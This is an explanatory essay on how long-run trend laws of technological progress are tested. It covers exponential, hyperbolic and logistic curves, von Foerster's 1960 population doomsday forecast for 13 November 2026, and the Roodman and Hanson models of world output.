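# Whether technological progress follows long-run trend laws, and how such claims are tested

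## What a trend law of technological progress claims

A trend law of technological progress is a claim that some measure of progress has followed a fixed mathematical curve over a long period and will continue to. A familiar example is Moore's law, under which the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Other trend laws cover the whole world economy or, like the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", everything since the first living cells. Kurzweil argues that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage produces better methods for making the next. People who disagree about such laws often use the same data but differ over which curve to fit, what drives it, and how far to extend it past the last data point.

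The answers affect decisions. Roodman (2020) wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether the course of human history can help predict the future the organization is trying to influence.

### Fit, mechanism and continuation

A trend law makes three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the curve closely fits the past data. The second is that some identifiable process, such as reinvestment or imitation, makes the measure grow in that way. The third is that this process will continue, under similar enough conditions, through the forecast period.

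A curve can fit data with no mechanism behind it. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a much-quoted model of the American outbreak took the hump-shaped course of the epidemics in Wuhan and Italy, matched the first part of the hump to US data and projected the rest. It did not represent how fast the virus passed from person to person. Roodman discusses this model to defend his own work on world output against the charge that it also lacks a mechanism. His growth equation is a special case of models that economists already teach, in which people reinvest part of their output in labour, capital and skills.

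But a plausible mechanism does not guarantee that a trend will continue. Projected forward, Roodman's equation has the world economy reaching infinite size within a few decades, and he concedes that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. A factor whose effect has been too small to matter, such as the time people need to adopt an invention or the stock of natural resources, may come to dominate. The philosopher Karl Popper warned that a trend is not a law, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it.

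### The four curves

Most of the debate is about four curves. They are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. In the table, y is the measure of progress, t is time and y₀ is the starting value of y.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time | On a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
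| Exponential | y = y₀·e^(rt) | Constant, at ln 2 / r (roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate) | A straight line |
| Hyperbolic | y = y₀·(1 − t/T)^(−1/B) | Shrinks: each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before | Bends upwards and becomes vertical at date T |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1)·e^(−kt)) | Almost constant at first, then longer; no further doubling once y passes L/2 | A straight line that bends over and goes flat |
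| Sum of exponentials | y = a₁·e^(r₁t) + a₂·e^(r₂t) + … | Constant for long stretches, with quick drops between them | Straight stretches, each steeper than the last, with bends between |

Exponential growth results when the yearly increase is proportional to the current level, dy/dt = r·y. The percentage growth rate r never changes.

Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above zero; if B were zero, growth would be exponential. The percentage growth rate is s·y^B, which rises as y grows, and B, the scale effect, determines how strongly it rises. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. If y starts at y₀, it becomes infinite at time T = 1/(s·B·y₀^B), called the finite-time singularity. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting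 Its Future* (2017) points out that the growth rate of a hyperbola climbs steadily throughout, so no particular date marks the start of the acceleration, even though the curve can look like a long calm followed by a sudden take-off.

A small change in a growth equation can turn very fast growth into growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg gives an example in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. If knowledge X grows at the rate X·(1 + log X), it follows a double exponential and stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite at a finite date. No historical series is clean enough to distinguish between these two equations.

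The logistic curve adds a ceiling, L, to exponential growth: dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L). *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that while y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms at the inflection point, y = L/2, and slows after that.

A sum of exponentials describes a history made of separate growth modes. Each term has its own constant rate, and the faster terms start out tiny and overtake the slower ones in turn. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output this way, with terms he identified with hunting, farming and industry. Over a long enough period such a sum resembles a hyperbola, though it never reaches infinity and its growth rate does not rise within a mode.

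### A worked example

Suppose a measure of progress, taken every two years, starts at 1.00 and reaches 2.87 after ten years. The table shows three curves that pass through both points. The hyperbola has B = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the exponential has a constant growth rate of about 11 per cent a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 20.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
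| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.91 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| 8 | 2.34 | 2.32 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 50 | 19 | 194 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 20 | about 13,100 | 10 billion |

Through year 10 the columns never differ by more than 3 per cent, and estimates of population or output in past centuries surely have larger errors. By year 90 the hyperbola is 500 million times the logistic curve, and at year 100 it has no finite value. The ceiling of 20 is arbitrary, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 or 2 million would stay even closer to the exponential column over the first decade.

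A sum of exponentials is another possible form. If the exponential column had a second term that started at 0.0001 and grew at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, that term would add 0.015 in year 10, too little to notice, and 7.2 million in year 50.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Forecasters often report R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the first six hyperbolic values above, which treats them as exponential, gives an R² above 0.999 even though an exponential is the wrong curve. Almost any smooth rising curve will have a high R² on a series that rises smoothly.

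Roberts and Pashler made the general case in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, writing about psychology, where researchers had long offered close fits as support for their theories. They argue that a reader who knows only that a theory fits the data still needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, and how likely those outcomes were in the first place. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, they say that a fit means something only if the theory might plausibly have failed to fit. This is a problem for trend laws because few people expected population or computing power to fall, so a good fit gives little support to a law that rules out only a fall.

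The ceiling of an S-curve is also hard to estimate from early data. Sandberg and colleagues show that data from before the inflection point reveal a lot about the growth rate and almost nothing about the ceiling. They construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, so even infinitely many error-free measurements below that level could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Fits to real data tend to err by placing the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the same bias and recommends trying several weightings of the data and choosing the one that gives the highest ceiling. Oil production is the standard example of such forecasts failing. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later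 forecasts announced an imminent peak while production kept rising.

Artificial intelligence is a recent case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes at a stated success rate. An exponential fits METR's series for leading models from 2019 on with an R² of 0.98. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the same kind of data, covering fifteen models up to November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. Their estimate is somewhat suspect because the bias in S-curve fitting would produce an inflection like this one, less than six months before the newest data point. They also minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas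 METR fits its logarithm, and on the raw scale the few longest horizons almost entirely determine the fit.

Prior beliefs can also influence the choice of curve. Sandberg suspects that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. He also finds economists choosing equations for the growth of knowledge that exclude explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic.

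### What to measure

Progress has no natural unit, so the trend law can depend on how progress is measured. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an essay from a technology-policy think tank, observes that computer processing power has grown exponentially but that its relation to economic value is far from linear: at some points more power adds little value, and at others a small increase adds a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a computer's usefulness rose with the logarithm of its power. Each doubling of power would then add the same amount of usefulness, so an engineer measuring power would correctly report exponential growth, while a user measuring usefulness would correctly report steady, linear growth.

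Science behaves similarly. Hanson, drawing on the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, gives a doubling time of 20 years for important discoveries, 15 for scientific journals and 10 for the number of American engineers. Over a century, those rates multiply the totals by 32, about 100 and about 1,000. Sandberg cites a more extreme version, Rescher's law, which says that first-rate findings grow only with the logarithm of investment in research, so exponential growth in investment produces only linear growth in major findings.

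The common measures of technological progress each have a known weakness. Population tracked human productive ability fairly well while most people lived near subsistence, but in the last century or so wealth has grown much faster than population. Output covers everything people pay for, but statisticians have to value it using prices, which also change with demand. Cost and performance are precise measures for a single product but uninformative about the rest of the economy. Counts of inventions or patents give the microchip and a trivial gadget equal weight, and companies sometimes file patents for purely defensive reasons. The type of curve can also depend on the measure. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports exponential growth in patents and hyperbolic growth in world population. METR's time horizon defines capability relative to one particular suite of software tasks,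 as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes.

### Nine claims under one name

The word "singularity" causes much of the confusion in this field. Sandberg lists nine meanings, six of which concern growth. "Accelerating change" is exponential or faster growth in technology. "Self-improving technology" means that better tools speed up the development of the next ones, and an "intelligence explosion" is the same feedback in intelligence, with smarter systems designing still smarter ones. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics. An "inflexion point" is when growth on a logistic curve stops accelerating and starts slowing. "Infinite progress" means that the rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time, though Sandberg remarks that few if any people find this plausible.

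The remaining three do not require a particular curve: the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon beyond which nobody can foresee events, and a phase transition to a new form of organisation.

Two people who both expect a singularity may therefore expect opposite things, one a slowdown and the other an explosion, and they need different evidence. Long historical series bear on accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor undermine the idea of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. If a growth equation has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it goes to infinity at a particular date, he takes this as a sign that the equation will stop being valid before then, but not as a reason to reject it as a description of the growth so far. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes the term "singularity" as inconsistent and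 now little used among alignment researchers.

### Kinds of test

Researchers test trend laws in five main ways, which differ a good deal in how much they can reveal.

- Goodness of fit measures how far the past data lie from the curve.
- A comparison with rival curves sets several candidates against the same data. Hanson found an average error of 1.8 per cent for a sum of four exponentials against 10 per cent for a hyperbola, although four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.
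- A search for structural breaks checks whether the parameters of the curve change at some date.
- A hindcast uses only the data available at a past date and scores the result against what followed, as when Roodman fitted his model to world output up to 1700 and checked it against the figure for 1820.
- A forecast stated in advance commits its maker to a curve before the outcome exists.

A hindcast differs from an advance forecast even when the later data are left out of the fit, because whoever runs it already knows what happened, and that knowledge can guide the choice of model. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did not have that knowledge in 1960, when they fitted a hyperbola to world population and published the date on which it would become infinite.

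## Population, ideas and the forecast for 13 November 2026

A feedback between people and ideas could explain why world population once followed a hyperbola. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use an invention, because a better plough design does not wear out when a second farmer copies it. So a larger population improves its techniques faster. Better techniques let the same land feed more people, who speed up invention again.

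### Kremer's two equations

The economist Michael Kremer put this feedback into mathematical form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His first equation says how many people a given technology can feed. Land is fixed, so output is Y = A·p^α, where p is population, A is the level of technology and α is a number below 1: doubling the workforce on the same fields less than doubles the harvest. Output per head therefore falls as people multiply. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that they multiply until output per head reaches a subsistence level m, which gives

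p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

The second equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people who can have ideas:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p.

By the first equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Substituting the second equation gives (dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α), or

dp/dt = s·p², with s = g/(1−α).

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of exactly 1. Its solution is p = p₀/(1 − s·p₀·t), and the population becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 1/(s·p₀). A population of 1 billion initially growing at 0.5 per cent a year reaches 2 billion after 100 years, 4 billion after 150 and 8 billion after 175, and becomes infinite after 200.

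The two equations produce the infinite value only in combination, and only if people multiply as fast as the food supply allows, however fast that is. If technology is fixed, the first equation gives a constant population, and if population is fixed, the second gives ordinary exponential growth in technology.

Kremer also allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. If the growth rate of technology is g·p·A^(−θ), the same substitution gives B = 1 − θ·(1−α). With α at two-thirds and θ at 1, B falls to two-thirds. The population still becomes infinite at a finite date, but later. Roodman's model of world output generalises this feedback.

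### The 1960 equation

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, reached almost the same equation 33 years earlier without mentioning land or technology. He and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, started from the standard logistic model, in which crowding slows population growth because individuals compete for food. They argued that crowding need not slow growth in a species that communicates. Humans form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming hunger and disease, so the population's growth rate might rise with its size.

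To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding those that seemed to copy one another, and fitted the curve by least squares. With t as the calendar year, the result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

They put the error at ±5.5 years for the singularity date, ±14 for the constant 179 and ±0.009 for the exponent. The exponent corresponds to a B of 1.01, almost the value in Kremer's simplest model. The population estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average. On this curve, the population doubles in about half the time left before the singularity. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) calculates a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

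The paper included a rough hindcast of how closely past rulers could have predicted the singularity from the population figures of their own day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The calculation assumed that all three would have chosen a hyperbola. Extending the curve backwards gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, several times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

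Later estimates of past populations fit the curve less well. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the population 2,000 years ago at about 300 million, whereas the 1960 formula gives 95 million. The gap narrows to about 15 per cent by 1804, when the population reached 1 billion.

### How the forecast fared

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

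| Year | 1960 formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 to 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |

The forecast did well for three decades, and where it erred it was too low, as the table shows. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two checks published in *Science* during that time: James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). In a 2026 reassessment in *Science*, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes that demographers' official projections in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly came out too low and that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate.

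Accounts differ slightly on when the population fell behind the formula. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. A straight line from 5 billion in 1987 to 6 billion in 1999 crosses the formula's curve between 1993 and 1994, so the disagreement is within the error of the estimates.

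The growth rate, however, had stopped following the curve about twenty years before the population did. Johansen and Sornette list the year the population passed each billion, which is enough to compare average growth rates.

| Period | Population | Actual growth per year | Growth per year on the 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804–1927 | 1 to 2 billion | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 billion | 1.2% | 1.2% |
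| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 billion | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Population grew faster than the curve predicted until the early 1970s, and the resulting lead took two decades to disappear. In 1987 Umpleby correctly found that the population was still ahead of the forecast, but growth had been slowing for years, while the hyperbola required it to speed up. Testing the law's central claim, that growth rises with population, would have revealed the failure much sooner than testing the population total.

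About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The forecast was too high even allowing for its stated margin of error. Moving the singularity 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026).

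### Whether the authors meant it

Von Foerster chose Friday, 13 November 2026, his own birthday, as doomsday from a range of eleven years. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. Luis Rocha, who discussed von Foerster's paper with him, objects in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that Birchenall's reassessment overlooks the joke. Rocha says the aim was to show that a model with fixed parameters is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to urge people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and his paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", which would regulate population as a thermostat regulates temperature.

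But in public, von Foerster and his co-authors stood by their method and conclusions when *Science* printed letters calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", SciTechDaily recounts. For decades, textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography mostly cited the equation at face value. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, notes in his essay *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* was about to publish, learned at the last moment that the letter was itself a joke, and hurriedly revised his answer.

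The 1960 paper can be read as a conditional projection or as a prediction. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had over the previous two thousand years, and on that reading a fall in birth rates cannot refute it. But the paper also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and it concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. Whatever von Foerster believed, the curve is a fair test of hyperbolic extrapolation, because he published its constants in advance and others used them as a forecast.

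### Kremer's two tests

A good fit to total population does not show that ideas were the cause, so Kremer tried to test the mechanism more directly in two ways.

The first uses the prediction that the growth rate is proportional to the population. Kremer took population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and regressed growth in each period on population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point higher annual growth. The 1960 curve implies nearly the same figure, about 0.53 points at a population of 1 billion. The two figures are hardly independent, since both rest on historical estimates of the same population.

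This result counts against a constant exponential, under which the growth rate would be unrelated to population, but it is not specific to Kremer's mechanism. In any series that speeds up, high growth comes late, when the total is also high, so Hanson's sequence of exponential modes would also produce a positive slope. The ancient figures are also largely guesswork, and Ben Garfinkel, in a later reanalysis, disputes how much support the pre-industrial data give.

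Kremer's second test compares regions that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas left five such regions: the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If all five started with similar techniques and population densities, the larger regions had more people and so should have produced more ideas. They should also have been more densely settled by about 1500, when European voyages reconnected the world.

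The ranking broadly matched the prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming but less than a tenth of that density. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who had a smaller set of tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

This is the better of the two tests because no smooth curve guaranteed the ranking, which could easily have come out differently, but it covers only five cases. Larger land masses also have more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which Jared Diamond has used to explain Eurasia's lead, so size may have helped by providing more crops and livestock as well as more inventors. A small isolated group can also lose skills when the few people who have them die. That would put Tasmania and Flinders Island at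 the bottom without telling us much about how fast large populations invent.

### Later fits and their dates

Later researchers have refitted the hyperbola and got quite different results. Johansen and Sornette began with a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as the population grows, because of inventions such as farming and fertiliser. If the ceiling rises more than proportionally to population, it stops limiting growth, which becomes hyperbolic. Their plain fit to population from year 0 to 1998 put the singularity at about 2078, with an exponent of 1.9, compared with von Foerster's 0.99. This lowers the scale effect, B, from 1.01 to about 0.53.

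Johansen and Sornette's data include three decades of slowing growth that came after von Foerster's work, which probably explains much of the change. Their fit also seems to depend mostly on recent years. With rounded constants, their formula gives little more than 10 million people in year 0, while they cite a figure of 300 million. They concede that many combinations of constants fit the data almost equally well.

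To narrow the date, Johansen and Sornette added "log-periodic" oscillations, which are waves around the curve that become shorter as the singularity approaches. This gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic series. The oscillations add adjustable parameters, and the agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it looks because they rise together. Johansen and Sornette treat the singularity as the sign of a change of regime that may already have begun when population growth peaked around 1970, and they do not expect infinite values in 2052. Under that interpretation, a population that levels off before 2052 fits the theory as well as one that keeps accelerating.

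*The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that population growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700. Before that, growth was exponential for a long time, with a time constant of about 3,000 years, and then gradually sped up. The test for a hyperbola uses the inverse of the population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line when B is 1 and reaches zero at the singularity. Yakovenko's line reaches zero in 2030, close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960, but the data depart from the line in the twenty-first century. He therefore replaces the singularity with a smooth peak, also in 2030.

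That forecast peak can soon be checked, and it comes about fifty years before the one the United Nations expects. Yakovenko's new curve is symmetrical about 2030, so taken literally it puts the population in 2060 back at its 2000 level of about 6 billion. The symmetry comes from the formula he chose, and nothing about families or mortality requires it.

The physicists Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, examine growth rates directly, using 206 data points they smoothed from scattered sources. They find that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2026 describes about 290 years of population growth very well, and that a reversed pattern has held for the past six decades. Before the hyperbolic period, they find long stretches of exponential growth at different rates and more than 500 years around the Roman era with almost no growth.

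Both refits undercut the 1960 subtitle's claim that the hyperbola describes two millennia of growth. It describes roughly three centuries, and earlier centuries do not lie on the same curve. To make the point, Birchenall notes that an observer in 200 BC who extended Neolithic trends would have predicted today's population for the year 1000.

### What falling birth rates refute

The curve failed because of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too. Dalkhat Ediev is a demographer at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. He explains in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, that the great acceleration came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survive,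 that source of acceleration runs out.

Further acceleration would have had to come from more births, which biology limits. On the 1960 curve, growth in 2020 should have been about 14 per cent a year. If a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, each would need to have a baby about every 21 months, even if nobody died. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they would like far fewer children, about two. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Today's global rate is slightly below that, but world population is still rising because death rates have fallen too.

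Kremer's first equation no longer holds after the demographic transition. It assumes that extra output leads to more people until income falls back to subsistence, but the richest countries have some of the lowest birth rates. Kremer expected this, and in a fuller version of his model population growth rises with income at first, then falls once people are rich enough. That version has no population singularity, but it also lacks the simple rule that made the 1960 curve easy to extend.

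In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen offered another way to join the two phases. In his model, as Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues describe it, each additional person raises the number of people the Earth can support by an amount c. Growth is faster than exponential when c is above 1, and the population levels off when c is below 1. If c shrinks as the population grows, the model produces both the acceleration and the slowdown. In the model, the slowdown comes from a shortage of room or resources, whereas Pielke attributes it to families choosing to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and cities grew. The model may therefore match the shape of population growth but have the wrong cause for the slowdown.

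The transition does not test the second equation, in which more people produce more ideas. Ediev thinks von Foerster's fit may reflect a real feedback in which larger populations produce more knowledge and knowledge helps more people survive. But the equation alone does not imply accelerating progress. If the population stays constant, technology grows exponentially at the constant rate g·p, and if the population shrinks, technological growth slows. For the acceleration to resume, something else, possibly AI, would have to increase the production of ideas as population growth once did.

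Birchenall warns against extending the new trend as confidently as the old one. Parodying von Foerster, he writes that if Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year were a universal law, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would actually leave about 2 million people on that date.) He applies the same caution to AI forecasts, where rapid progress may be real and important without accelerating forever.

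## Ten thousand years of world output: smooth acceleration or separate jumps

World output is a better measure than population for testing whether progress accelerates, because output kept growing quickly after birth rates fell. Economists call it gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In the series Roodman assembled, GWP rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

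Growth in world output has sped up over the past ten thousand years, but researchers disagree about how. Roodman treats the record as one continuous acceleration disturbed by random shocks, so acceleration is the economy's normal behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson treats it as a few eras of steady growth with fast transitions between them, so growth accelerates only when a new era begins.

### Roodman's equation

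Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the hyperbolic equation and adds two terms. In each instant, output Y changes by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW.

The term with s represents growth from reinvested output, and B is the scale effect. The term with δ covers steady losses, such as skills dying out. The last term is a random shock, where dW is one tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shock.

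To fit the equation, Roodman picks trial values for s, B, δ and σ, starts from the output observed at one date, say 1700, and calculates the probability of every possible output at the next date, 1820. He notes how probable the actual 1820 figure was, repeats this for each pair of neighbouring dates, and keeps the values that make the whole record most probable. The calculation is possible because the shock term's unusual form allows the substitution X = Y^(−B) to turn the equation into one that finance specialists had already solved. In that equation, X reaching zero corresponds to output reaching infinity. He concedes that this form makes B govern both growth and randomness, so the model may misjudge how random history was.

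The equation has to include shocks because hyperbolic growth magnifies them. In Kremer's model, the population of 1 billion that became infinite after 200 years would take 300 years if a plague killed a third of it at the start. After 150 years, it would be 1.3 billion instead of 4 billion, so the shortfall would have grown from one third to two thirds. Under exponential growth, the shortfall would have stayed at one third.

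The usual method fits a smooth curve and attaches a separate random error to each data point, which treats the shortfall in year 150 as unrelated to the plague. Kremer did better, because he predicted the growth in each period from the population at its start. But his errors are inconsistent, because applying his rule twice for five years gives a different result from applying it once for ten years. Roodman tested Kremer's method and his own on artificial histories with a known B of 0.552. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. Roodman acknowledges that his method was bound to do better, because his own equation had generated the histories.

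Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using real data from 10,000 BC onwards. An economy ten times larger would therefore grow about 3.5 times as fast. In simulations starting from 2019, half of the futures reach infinite output by 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. Other data, such as annual figures after 1950 or three guesses reaching back to one million BC, give a B between 0.43 and 0.63 and a median year for infinite output between 2041 and 2073.

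The 10^−69 should not be taken literally, because it assumes that the equation is correct. The same method gives world population a chance below 10^−82 of never becoming infinite, although population growth has been slowing for half a century. The median year for output to become infinite has also moved later, from 2031 when Roodman ended the series in 2000 to 2047 with 19 more years of data.

### How well the equation fits

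Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the outcomes his model predicts, but a calibrated model would put only about a fifth of independent observations there.

The percentiles come from 10,000 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BC, and the observations are points along one real history. A history near the middle of the range in 1200 will usually still be near it in 1300, so the points are far from independent. The simulated histories also vary widely, with a median explosion year of 1527 and a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Roodman also fitted the constants to this same record, so staying near the middle of such a wide range is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

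Roodman's own tests of fit are more informative. He calculates the percentile at which each observation falls in the distribution predicted from the previous one. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each should be unrelated to the last. They pass the test for even spread (p = 0.49), though he warns that this may only reflect the small sample, and they fail the test for independence (p = 0.007).

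The table shows where Roodman's fitted equation goes wrong. The last column gives the equation's predictions based on the size of the economy in each period, leaving out the shocks.

| Period | GWP at the end, billion 1990 $ | Actual growth per year | Growth per year in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 2.0 | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000 BC–year 1 | 78 | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
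| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 0.37% |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–2000 | 36,806 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 2000–2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% | 6.0% |

For seventeen centuries, growth was between a quarter and two-thirds of what the equation gives. It was then faster than the equation gives for three centuries, and it has been much slower since 2000. Independent shocks would rarely produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

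In Roodman's hindcasts, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts made from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the growth up to that point. Three such results in a row would occur by chance somewhere in his 14 tests only about 1 per cent of the time. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is a considerable concession to the view that growth came in separate jumps.

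### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divides two million years of output into hunting, farming and industry modes. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he writes that output under industry has doubled about every 15 years over the past century, some sixty times faster than under farming, which implies that farming took about 900 years to double output. He describes each mode as roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, so hunting would have taken something like 100,000 years or more.

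The speed of a transition depends on how the modes combine. If their outputs simply add, the economy's growth rate is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. For the new mode's share to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, its output must grow 81-fold relative to the old mode's, which takes a little over six of the new mode's doubling times. That is nearly 6,000 years for farming and about 95 years for industry.

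Hanson also tries a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution. For two modes it can be written

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is 1, this is the simple sum. A value between 0 and 1 means the modes rely on each other, as a textile mill relies on sheep farms, and makes the transition 1/ρ times as long. Hanson's fit suggests that farming replaced hunting but that industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution the smoother transition. In this version of the model, that transition is still under way, and the economy is slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Growth has since slowed, however. In Roodman's series, output took 15 years to double from 1950 and 19 years from 2000.

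Each mode enlarged the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over. Extending both patterns, Hanson suggests that a new mode might appear within the next century and double output in a matter of days. A hundredth of 15 years is 55 days, and a hundredth of six years is about three weeks. His earlier post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), was more cautious and put the next doubling time anywhere between one month and four years. No new transition occurred between the two estimates, so the change came from reworking the same history. Hanson says the record only weakly suggests such a new mode, and the pattern rests on two transitions.

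A sum of exponentials is also hard to interpret as a mechanism. Roodman observes that this model implies the growth processes behind every later revolution already existed among our ape-like ancestors. If the industrial term always doubled every 15 years, it was worth less than 10^−200 of a dollar in 10,000 BC. The formula can describe when industry became important without explaining why it began.

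### What the ancient figures rest on

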